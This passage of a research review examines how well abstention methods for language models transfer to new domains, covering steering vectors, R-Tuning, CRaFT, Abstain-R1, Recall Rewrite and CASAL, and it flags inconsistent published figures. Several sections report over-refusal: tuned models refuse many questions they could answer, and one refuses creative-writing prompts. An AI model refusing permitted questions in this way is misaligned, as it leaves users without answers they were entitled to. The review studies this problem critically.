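Feature steering is clearly better in the first pair of rows and almost the same in the second, so its advantage over simply making abstention more attractive is uncertain on this benchmark. The choice of features matters, since steering with random features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6.

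MM-UPD is a stricter test because the team chose the settings on a different dataset. It pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the solvable one correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. The next table compares feature steering with the best of six methods that reject uncertain answers.

| What is wrong with the unsolvable version | No steering | Feature steering | Best rejection method |
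|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is missing from the options | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

Steering helped with all three problems, which is some of the best evidence that control can transfer to a new dataset. But it beat the best rejection method only when the question didn't fit the image. It fell furthest behind that method when the correct answer was missing, even though a quarter of the unanswerable GQA questions had that problem. The unsteered model may have abstained on few of those questions, in which case they would have contributed little to the choice of features.

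Better detection didn't always mean better steering. On GQA, one feature at layer 24 separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. On MM-UPD, the features were worst at detecting missing answers, yet steering raised the paired score by 5.6 points on those questions. It raised the score by only 4.2 points on questions that didn't fit the image, which the features detected much better. The best settings also changed, from layer 24 and a strength of 5 on UNK-VQA to layer 16 and a strength of 2 on MM-UPD.

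The team tested one small format change by rewording the "Unanswerable" option on UNK-VQA. Steering helped about as much as before when the option read "No listed answer is supported by the image". When it read "The image does not provide enough information", they report a rise in the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4, but their accuracies for that wording imply a fall from 38.4 to 36.4. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the claim that steering works equally well under every wording is still uncertain.

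### Steering vectors for other behaviours

Research on steering vectors for other behaviours is only indirect evidence about abstention, but it has tested more systematically whether steering still works when prompts change. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 datasets covering personality traits and attitudes such as sycophancy. They used two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Every question had two options, one of which showed the behaviour.

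They kept the type of question the same and added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the question. For each vector, they measured how much the model's preference for the target option increased per unit of steering strength. They call this slope steerability. To measure transfer from setting A to setting B, they divide the steerability of the vector built in A by that of a vector built in B, with both tested in B:

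relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

A value of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as one built for the new setting. This measure would also be useful for abstention, because a low value would mean that the vector failed to transfer, not that no vector works in the new domain. Researchers would have to calculate it separately for known and unknown questions, since a vector that makes the model refuse every question could otherwise score well.

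Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. If the same is true of abstention, a vector built with a prompt that invites "I don't know" may work less well with a prompt that doesn't.

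The effect of steering varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On several datasets, steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, even when the prompt was unchanged. Whether the desired answer was A or B explained part of this variation, but much of it remained unexplained. An abstention vector could similarly raise average abstention while making the model more willing to answer some questions whose answers it doesn't know.

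Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, widely available since February 2026), investigates why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. Braun used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind, and identified two properties of the source data that predict more reliable steering.

The first is how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences are both (1, 0), they point exactly along the average. If they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is still (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. Braun found that vectors steer less reliably when the differences agree less, as in the second example.

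The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Braun measures this with d′, calculated from the activations' positions along the vector rather than from the model's decisions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also built vectors with seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets. A low cosine similarity between abstention vectors from two domains therefore wouldn't prove that one will fail in the other's domain.

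Both predictors come from tests on new questions from the same datasets, so they explain unreliable steering better than failed transfer. They could be misleading about transfer. In the earlier toy example with known film questions and unknown chemistry questions, all the differences were identical and the groups separated perfectly, so both predictors would have their best possible values. The vector still failed on other combinations of subject and knowledge. Calculating the same two measures on a small labelled sample from the new domain would reveal the problem before anyone relied on the vector.

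## How abstention fine-tuning works and how far it transfers

Adding a fixed vector mostly moves a model's threshold for refusing. Fine-tuning could go further and teach the model to recognize questions it can't answer, including in new domains. But the model could instead learn to refuse the kinds of question that its training data happened to pair with "I don't know".

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* introduced refusal-aware instruction tuning in 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline. The main version has four steps:

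1. Ask the untuned model each training question once, and sort the questions into certain and uncertain sets by whether its answer matches the reference answer.
2. After each question, write the reference answer, followed by a prompt asking whether the model is sure.
3. End the example with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the examples. The loss covers the answer and the statement of certainty, but not the question.

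Here is one example of each kind, using questions from ParaRel, a dataset of short factual questions. The model's first answers are made up for illustration.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of? | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? |
| Model's first answer | Bulgaria | New York |
| Reference answer | Bulgaria | Miami |
| What the model learns to write | "Bulgaria", then "I am sure" | "Miami", then "I am unsure" |

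The second example trains the model to give an answer outside its knowledge, followed by a statement of doubt. The model still answers every question after training. Its confidence score combines the probability of its answer with the probability of "I am sure", and someone has to choose how high that score must be to accept an answer.

A second version, R-Tuning-R, replaces the reference answer to each uncertain question with a refusal, such as "It is not known". The model itself then determines when to abstain. Later papers often use "R-Tuning" to mean something closer to this version.

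### Is refusal a "meta-skill"?

*R-Tuning* tested transfer on three early LLaMA-type models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It trained them on 15 of ParaRel's 31 domains and tested them on the other 16. It split the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in the same way. Separately, it trained on a mix of five datasets and tested on a sixth, HaluEval-QA.

They measured performance by average precision (AP). To calculate it, rank a model's n answers from most to least confident. Let P(k) be the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. Then:

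AP = Σ (R(k+1) − R(k)) · P(k), summed from k = 0 to n − 1

AP is 100% if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. If the ranking is random, AP roughly equals the model's accuracy. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with the R-Tuning score first.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training domains | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
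| ParaRel, new domains | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, training subjects | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |
| HaluEval-QA, after training on five datasets | 73.9 / 72.1 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 80.4 / 75.7 |

On new domains and subjects, R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons, but the difference was large only in the 13B model. Part of that difference comes from a weak baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning scored much lower on the new ParaRel domains with the 13B model than with the 7B model. The 7B and 13B models also scored higher on new MMLU subjects than on the ones they had trained on. The new subjects were probably easier, because the models were more accurate on them before any fine-tuning. AP mixes accuracy with ranking, so a higher score could reflect easier questions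 or better transfer.

On HaluEval-QA, R-Tuning's advantage was 1 to 5 points. The team concludes that refusal is a task-independent "meta-skill" that improves with training on several tasks. The evidence for this is thin. HaluEval-QA resembles HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. Both supply background text and ask questions such as which of two things came first or won more. The team also doesn't report how a model trained on only one dataset performs on HaluEval-QA, so we can't tell whether the variety of tasks helped. On the five training datasets, R-Tuning had a lower AP than ordinary fine-tuning in 6 of 15 comparisons.

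AP is also limited because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. If a model's confidence in every answer halved in a new domain, AP would stay the same, but a model that abstains below 50% confidence might refuse every question. Confidence did shift between domains in this study. The team also trained a version that labels questions by how consistent ten sampled answers are. The 7B model trained this way had an average confidence 6 points above its accuracy on ParaRel's training domains and 13 points above on the new ones.

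In another test, models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of unanswerable questions from three datasets, including SelfAware. The test included no answerable questions, so it can't show whether the models also refuse questions they could answer.

### Over-refusal on new domains

The published results for R-Tuning-R make it possible to calculate over-refusal. They include the share of questions that the tuned model answers (s), the original model's accuracy on all the questions (a), and the original model's accuracy on the questions that the tuned model answers (b). The tuned model therefore answers a share s·b/a of the questions that the original model got right, and:

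over-refusal rate = 1 − s·b/a

For the 7B model on the new ParaRel domains, this is 1 − 0.281 × 0.631 / 0.344, or about 49%. A similar calculation gives abstention recall. In these figures, a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly once, so the model got some "known" questions right by luck.

| Model | Over-refusal, training domains | Over-refusal, new domains | Recall, training domains | Recall, new domains |
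|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 12% | 37% | 80% | 69% |
| 7B | 16% | 49% | 80% | 84% |
| 13B | 17% | 40% | 84% | 86% |

In the two larger models, recall was slightly higher on the new domains. Testing only unknown questions would therefore have made abstention appear to transfer perfectly, even though over-refusal had more than doubled. The 7B model's sensitivity (d′), calculated with the normal-distribution model used earlier for steering, fell from about 1.9 to 1.0, so it kept only about half of its ability to tell known from unknown questions.

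Over-refusal can also occur in the subjects a model was trained on. On MMLU, the 7B model refused 85% of the known questions in its training subjects and 82% in the new ones. The original model had answered only about 27% of MMLU questions correctly, so most of the training examples would have been refusals. Because the questions offer only a few options, many of its correct answers were probably guesses, which would make it hard to learn the difference between known and unknown questions.

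### Two causes of over-refusal

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2024) traces over-refusal to two problems with this kind of training data.

The first, which they call static conflict, is that very similar questions can have opposite labels. Suppose a model knows who was mayor of one small Bavarian town in 1911 but not who was mayor of the next town. Fine-tuning trains it to answer one question and refuse the other, although its activations for the two may be almost identical. If refusals are more common in the data, it may learn to refuse both. In several models and datasets, Zhu and colleagues found many refusal examples whose activations had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those of an example the model should answer.

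The second problem, dynamic conflict, is that the labels are based on what the model knew before training. Fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge it already has, so it may become able to answer a question that is still labeled for refusal. To measure this, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly, then retested it on the others. On MMLU, correctness rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5.

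That figure probably overstates the problem. Correctness on MMLU is the probability the model assigns to the right option, so a rise from 10% to 11% counts as an improvement. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, only about 12% of such questions improved after training on 1,000 examples. Many of those were probably still unknown by the usual definition.

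Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly, and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the similarity between its sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions that it answers correctly and confidently, then measure correctness again.
3. Discard any unknown question on which the copy does at least as well as the original.
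4. Keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain answers.
5. Train the original model on what remains, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unknown questions.

Step 4 reduces the number of similar questions with opposite labels. It also tends to remove questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so the model gets little training on its most confident errors.

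Zhu and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They also trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. The format stays the same in both cases, so these are tests of transfer to new datasets only. Their score can be simplified to:

score = c − w · (c₀ / w₀)

Here c and w are the shares of questions that the tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and c₀ and w₀ are the same shares for the original model. Refusing at random reduces both shares by the same proportion and gives a score of 0, so the score already includes the coin-toss comparison. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers on the held-out datasets, with the score in brackets.

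| Model and test | Original model | Labels based on correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 (11.1) | 54.7 / 35.9 (12.6) |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 (12.2) | 74.1 / 12.7 (21.4) |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 (4.7) | 15.8 / 22.4 (6.5) |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0 / 27.5 (0.4) |

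CRaFT scored higher than the basic method in all four tests, and in four others on the source datasets, but it gave fewer correct answers in seven of the eight. It scored higher mainly because it gave fewer wrong answers, so it made refusals more selective without recovering the correct answers that the basic method had lost.

CRaFT transferred poorly to Natural Questions. It more than halved Llama 3's correct answers there, and the result was hardly better than refusing at random. The same model had scored 21.5 on TriviaQA. Telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer gave a score of 5.0 on Natural Questions. Some of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself rather than over-refusal, because ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no refusals in the data, also reduced correct answers on Natural Questions, to 21.0%.

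### Adding retrieved documents

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, applied R-Tuning to Qwen2.5 7B using questions without documents, then tested it with ten documents in the prompt. They used a search system to find irrelevant documents that resembled the question. The model could still answer known questions from memory, so refusing one counts as over-refusal even when none of the documents helps.

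Other versions of the model were trained with documents in the prompt. One was trained with only irrelevant documents and learned to answer known questions and refuse unknown ones. Another was also trained on examples that mixed useful and irrelevant documents, and it learned to answer every question in those examples.

The published rates imply 300 test questions, 152 of them known. The next table gives the share of known and of unknown questions that each model refused.

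| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% |
| With irrelevant documents | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% |
| With both kinds of document | 0% / 3% | 2% / 10% |

When given irrelevant documents, even the original model refused about a third of the questions, at almost the same rate for known and unknown ones. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates. Without documents, the R-Tuned model had been moderately selective, refusing unknown questions more often than known ones, but adding the documents removed most of that difference.

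Training with irrelevant documents worked much better in that setting, presumably because the model had practised ignoring them. However, it lowered accuracy when one of the ten documents contained the answer. The original model answered 86% of these questions correctly, compared with 79% after R-Tuning and 64% after training with irrelevant documents. The last model had learned to decide whether to answer based on its own memory, so it sometimes refused even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding training examples with useful documents fixed this, but the model then refused very few unknown questions. None of these versions abstained well in all three settings.

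### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 worked examples, most of them drawn from 12 parts of AbstentionBench. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same question. The second stage used only maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

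| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable problem | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable problem | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of the problem's defect |

The model earns another point for following the required format. On an answerable problem that is too hard for the model, it loses no points for guessing but loses one for admitting ignorance. This reward trains the model to notice defective questions but discourages it from abstaining when it lacks the knowledge or ability to answer.

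We can calculate how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let u be the probability that the problem is unanswerable, p the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and r the reward for abstaining if it isn't. Abstaining earns more on average when:

u > (1 + p) / (1 + p + r)

If p is 0.5, the model should abstain only if it is at least 60% sure that the problem is unanswerable and can explain why, or at least 83% sure if it can't explain why. Removing the penalty for abstaining on answerable problems raised recall from 68% to 82%, but over-refusal rose from 20% to 36%.

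Abstain-R1's results varied a lot across three multiple-choice question sets that were not in its training data. The arrows show the change from the original model.

| Test | Abstention recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
| PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |

The gain on PopQA is large, with little downside. On Carnatic music, a specialist subject that models know little about, both rates rose by a few points, so the model abstained slightly more often but hardly got better at choosing when to abstain. On MMLU, recall didn't improve.

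The team also reports results for eight domains. The first stage of Abstain-R1's training included examples from all eight, so none was held out, but only maths was part of the second stage. In maths, recall rose from 6% to 69%, over-refusal fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, and accuracy on answerable problems rose from 47% to 71%. In world knowledge, recall rose from 21% to 59%, but over-refusal also rose, from 22% to 39%, and accuracy fell from 43% to 37%. In medicine, recall rose from 0% to 53% and over-refusal from 5% to 11%.

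A version that skipped the first stage is a better test of transfer, because it trained only on maths problems. Its recall across the eight domains rose from 9% to 65%, while over-refusal fell from 19% to 12.5%. Liang and colleagues don't break these results down by domain, but their other figures imply that maths makes up about a third of the test. Even if this version declined every unanswerable maths problem, it must have declined about half of the unanswerable questions in the other seven domains, up from about 11%. Its over-refusal rate on those domains can't have been much above 18%, down from 26%.

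This is good evidence that training on one subject can make a model abstain more selectively in others, though some of the gain may come from learning the required refusal format. The transfer didn't extend to explanations, since this version correctly identified what was wrong in only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions.

### Removing facts that the model doesn't know

Abstention training can also change which facts a model learns to state. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,467 replies from ordinary conversations so that they contained only facts the base model, Qwen3 4B, already knew. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each reply into separate claims. A stronger model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no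 more than two get a contradicting one.

About 21% of the factual claims failed this test. The stronger model removed those claims and rewrote the replies, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little was left. There were 302 such refusals.

In another experiment, the team kept the number of refusals at 302 and varied the share of known claims in the other replies. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 requests, compared with 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know therefore seems to suppress abstention, even when the number of refusals in the data stays the same. This may be a weakness of the main version of R-Tuning, which trains the model to write "Miami" before it says it is unsure.

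Becker and colleagues tested refusals on new kinds of question with UnknownBench, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions contain false premises (FalseQA) or invented concepts (NEC), or are real search questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones (RefuNQ). The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on the original replies with Recall Rewrite. The over-refusal rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall, and d′ again assumes normal distributions.

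| Test | Abstention recall | Over-refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 0.7 → 0.9 |

F1 rose on all three tests, with the largest gain on NEC, from 56 to 69. But over-refusal roughly doubled on every test, while sensitivity fell on one, stayed the same on another and rose slightly on the third. Most of the F1 gain therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing, as with a fixed steering vector.

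The Recall Rewrite model also became more cautious about requests that don't depend on factual knowledge. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

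## CASAL, which trains a layer to imitate steering, against standard fine-tuning

R-Tuning and other forms of abstention fine-tuning train a model on the replies it writes, while CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning; Yang, Qiu et al., 2025) trains on the model's activations. CASAL uses an abstention vector to set a target activation for each training question, then changes the weights of one layer so that the model's activations move towards those targets without steering. "Amortized" means that the steering is done once, during training, instead of every time the model replies.

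The experiments compare CASAL with three standard fine-tuning methods, partly on a dataset not used to train any of them. They also include a smaller comparison with run-time steering.

### How CASAL works

Yang and colleagues mainly study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. For this model, the method has six steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times. Label the question as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discard the rest.
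2. Run the model on each remaining question, and record the activations entering and leaving layer 16 at the question's last token.
3. Build a difference-in-means abstention vector r from the activations leaving layer 16.
4. Set a target for each question by adding 4r to its recorded activation if it is unknown, or subtracting 4r if it is known.
5. Train part of layer 16 to turn the activations entering the layer into these targets.
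6. Put the new weights back into the model.

Write h(x) for the original activation leaving layer 16 and ĥ(x) for the activation after training. The targets are:

t(x) = h(x) + 4r for unknown questions

t(x) = h(x) − 4r for known questions

The loss is the average squared distance from the target, calculated separately for each group and then added:

loss = mean over U of ‖t(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + mean over K of ‖t(x) − ĥ(x)‖²

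In the earlier toy example, a known film question had the activation (1, 2, 7), an unknown one had (4, 2, 7), and the balanced vector was (3, 0, 0). The target for the unknown question is (16, 2, 7), and the target for the known one is (−11, 2, 7), so the gap between the two questions grows from 3 to 27. In general, a layer that reached every target exactly would multiply the distance between the two group averages by nine.

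CASAL's loss does not use the words of a reply. The model already tends to abstain when its activations lie far enough in one direction, and CASAL relies on the later layers to turn the trained layer's new activations into an answer or a refusal.

CASAL can train just one weight matrix in the layer, with about 59 million of the model's 8 billion weights. Yang and colleagues trained two matrices in the layer's feed-forward network separately and together, and found no significant difference. Hallucination fell at every labelling threshold they tried, from three to eight answers out of ten.

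### Why CASAL isn't a fixed vector

CASAL's results are easy to mistake for evidence that abstention vectors transfer, but its trained layer doesn't add the same vector to every question. Suppose it could only do that, and added c·r to every activation. The loss would be:

(4 − c)²·‖r‖² + (4 + c)²·‖r‖²

This is smallest when c is 0, which leaves the original layer unchanged. Any improvement in the loss must therefore come from treating some questions differently from others.

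The loss also determines how the ideal layer would treat a question it is unsure about. Let p be the probability that a question is unknown, judging only from its activation and giving the two groups equal weight. The shift that minimizes the loss is:

shift = 4·(2p − 1)·r

A question with a p of 0.9 gets 3.2r, which pushes the model towards abstaining. A question with a p of 0.1 gets −3.2r, which pushes it towards answering, and one with a p of 0.5 gets no push. A single trained matrix can only approximate this rule, but the result resembles gated steering with the detector built into the layer.

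CASAL also imitates better steering than a developer could use directly. Step 4 uses the labels to choose the direction, and only the training questions have labels. To choose the direction for a user's question, the developer would need a detector to predict its label.

That built-in detector could fail in a new domain. If the layer treats an unknown question as known, it pushes the model towards answering, which a working fixed abstention vector never does. If CASAL transfers successfully, that is therefore evidence that something in the activations still distinguishes known from unknown questions in the new domain, but not that adding r to every question would work there.

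Another possible problem is that the loss covers only the last token of each question, while the new weights affect every token the model reads or writes. This doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general abilities much. After training, it still scored 68.0% on MMLU. Its score fell from 77.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K and from 33.3% to 33.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but both drops are within the error ranges.

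### The standard methods

Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to a question, scores them with a reward, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely.

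All three use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them.

For a prompt with a preferred reply and a dispreferred one, the DPO loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β·[ln(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − ln(P(dispreferred)/P₀(dispreferred))])

P is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under a frozen reference model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other one, so whether DPO teaches a model to abstain or to guess depends on which reply is marked as preferred.

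### Results on new questions

Yang and colleagues tested how well CASAL training transfers from the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA to the web part, from one group of PopQA questions to another, and from TriviaQA to EntityQA. EntityQA is based on the players, films, cities and songs used by Ferrando and colleagues. The table shows percentages before and after training, with the reported error ranges.

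| Trained on → tested on | | Hallucination on unknown questions | Over-refusal | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA Wikipedia → web | Before | 50.7 ± 1.1 | 7.9 ± 2.0 | 95.8 ± 1.2 |
| | After | 32.4 ± 1.3 | 11.7 ± 2.2 | 90.1 ± 1.3 |
| PopQA group 1 → group 2 | Before | 74.4 ± 1.6 | 18.2 ± 1.5 | 91.1 ± 0.9 |
| | After | 23.4 ± 1.9 | 19.1 ± 1.3 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| TriviaQA → EntityQA | Before | 50.7 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 1.5 | 95.8 ± 2.3 |
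| | After | 11.7 ± 1.7 | 13.8 ± 1.6 | 95.8 ± 1.6 |

Moving from Wikipedia to web questions within TriviaQA is a mild shift, because both parts consist of trivia questions, though their supporting documents came from different places. The two parts also share at least 40,000 questions, since the labelled data contain 61,888 Wikipedia questions and 76,496 web questions, but TriviaQA has only about 95,000 distinct questions. Unless the team removed the duplicates, some test questions may also have been training questions.

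Even so, much of the benefit disappeared on the web questions. On the Wikipedia questions, training reduced hallucination from 48.2% to 20.5% and slightly reduced over-refusal, from 9.1% to 8.3%. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.4 to 2.2. On the web questions, it rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, about a third of the Wikipedia gain and not much more than the error ranges could explain. Some of the Wikipedia gain may come from training on those questions.

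CASAL transferred much better between the PopQA groups. It raised d′ from 0.3 to 1.6 on the second group, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 on the first. However, Yang and colleagues don't explain how they formed the groups. PopQA covers 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a country's capital. If the groups contain different kinds, this is good evidence of transfer to new subjects. If they are a random split, it only shows that CASAL works on new questions like the ones it trained on. The similar results on both groups fit a random split slightly better.

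Accuracy on known PopQA questions also fell by about seven points, while over-refusal rose by only one. Transfer didn't cause the drop in accuracy, since accuracy fell almost as much in the training group, from 90.8% to 85.2%.

The next table compares CASAL with the standard methods on two of these tests. The last column is again calculated from the hallucination and over-refusal rates.

| Test | Method | Hallucination | Over-refusal | Accuracy | d′ |
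|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA web | CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 1.6 |
| | SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 1.4 |
| EntityQA | CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| | SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% | 1.3 |
| | DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% | 1.7 |
| | GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% | 2.1 |

On the web questions, SFT reduced hallucination compared with the original model but left d′ at 1.4, so it mostly made the model more willing to refuse. CASAL had slightly lower rates of both hallucination and over-refusal than SFT. Its over-refusal rate was 3.4 points lower, more than the error range of 2.2 points.

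EntityQA is a more demanding test because it is a separate dataset with a different style of question, though the replies are still short open answers. CASAL did better than all three standard methods on every measure, so its lead doesn't depend on how much a user minds over-refusal. Its lead over SFT is large, while GRPO comes close on hallucination and trails mainly on over-refusal and accuracy. If these figures are right, they are some of the best published evidence that a method based on abstention vectors can transfer better than standard fine-tuning, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

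### Inconsistent figures for EntityQA

The original model's reported hallucination rate (50.74%) and accuracy (95.82%) are the same on EntityQA and TriviaQA's web questions. Two different datasets would be very unlikely to match on both figures to the second decimal place. The error ranges for these averages differ between the datasets, which makes the ranges hard to trust too.

Another comparison in the same paper gives different figures for the original model on EntityQA, with an over-refusal rate of 8.9% instead of 12.9% and an accuracy of 88.6% instead of 95.8%. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the TriviaQA figures into the EntityQA column by mistake. In that case, we don't know how much CASAL reduced hallucination on EntityQA, because the original model's figures are wrong. This mistake alone wouldn't affect the comparison between CASAL and the other trained models.

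A second problem does affect that comparison. The separate table gives results on known questions for models trained and tested on the same dataset, so readers can see what each method loses when it trains on TriviaQA instead of EntityQA.

| Method | Over-refusal after training on EntityQA | Over-refusal after training on TriviaQA | Accuracy after training on EntityQA | Accuracy after training on TriviaQA |
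|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASAL | 6.8% | 13.8% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 11.1% | 29.8% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 17.7% | 22.0% | 89.8% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 16.7% | 17.3% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

As expected, the three standard methods refuse more known questions and answer fewer correctly when trained on another dataset, though the change is tiny for GRPO. CASAL also refuses more known questions, but its accuracy rises by about six points. It would be surprising for a model to answer EntityQA questions better after training on a different dataset, especially while refusing twice as many of them.

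The two experiments may have used different EntityQA questions. An easier set in the transfer test could explain CASAL's higher accuracy, but the other methods would then probably have improved too, and none did. The 95.8% could also be another copying mistake. If CASAL's real accuracy were 89.9%, it would still beat the other methods, but its lead over DPO would be only 2.5 points.

The revised version from December 2025 contains all of these inconsistencies. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR machine learning conference, makes the same main claims in its abstract, including that CASAL generalizes effectively to new domains. The abstract gives no figures for EntityQA, so it doesn't show which of the conflicting figures are correct.

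### Judging abstention by phrases

Yang and colleagues detect abstention by searching each reply for phrases such as "cannot confirm", "do not have" and "difficult to", rather than by using a language model as a judge. A reply to an unknown question counts as a hallucination if it contains none of the phrases, and a reply to a known question counts as a refusal if it contains any of them. A reply counts as accurate if the correct answer appears anywhere in it.

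These rules can misclassify both correct and invented answers. If a model correctly names a pianist and adds that the pianist played works that are difficult to perform, the reply counts as a refusal. If it invents a mayor for the small Bavarian town and adds that early records are difficult to find, the reply counts as an abstention.

Some correct answers clearly did count as refusals. On the known EntityQA questions, CASAL's over-refusal rate and accuracy add up to 109.6%, so at least 9.6% of its replies must have counted as both. The general formula is:

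smallest possible overlap = over-refusal rate + accuracy − 100%

On the same test, the overlap is at least 10.6% for SFT, 9.4% for DPO and 2.5% for GRPO. A reply that contains the correct answer is hardly a refusal, so real over-refusal can't be much higher than the share of known questions without a correct answer. That share is 4.2% for CASAL and 19.2% for SFT, so CASAL still does better, but the comparison depends even more on the doubtful accuracy figure.

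The overlap is even larger for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that can answer questions about images. After CASAL training on questions about photographs of food, its over-refusal rate rose from 13.9% to 25.4% and its accuracy from 76.7% to 90.4%. At least 15.8% of its replies to known questions therefore counted as both refusals and correct answers. One possible reason is that the trained model writes longer and more cautious replies, which are more likely to include both a listed phrase and the right name.

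The list also misses many real abstentions. Yang and colleagues print ten replies from the trained Llama model to each of four unknown questions. Nearly all of the 40 replies decline to answer, at least at first, but only about a quarter contain a phrase from the published list. The ten replies about the religion of a Father Jean Bernard use other wording, such as "I am unable to verify" and "I couldn't find", so all ten count as hallucinations under the stated rule.

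A hallucination rate of 11.7% would be impossible if most of CASAL's abstentions looked like these, so the evaluation probably used a longer list than the published one. That omission would be easy to fix, but until it is fixed, nobody can reproduce the hallucination rates from the description.

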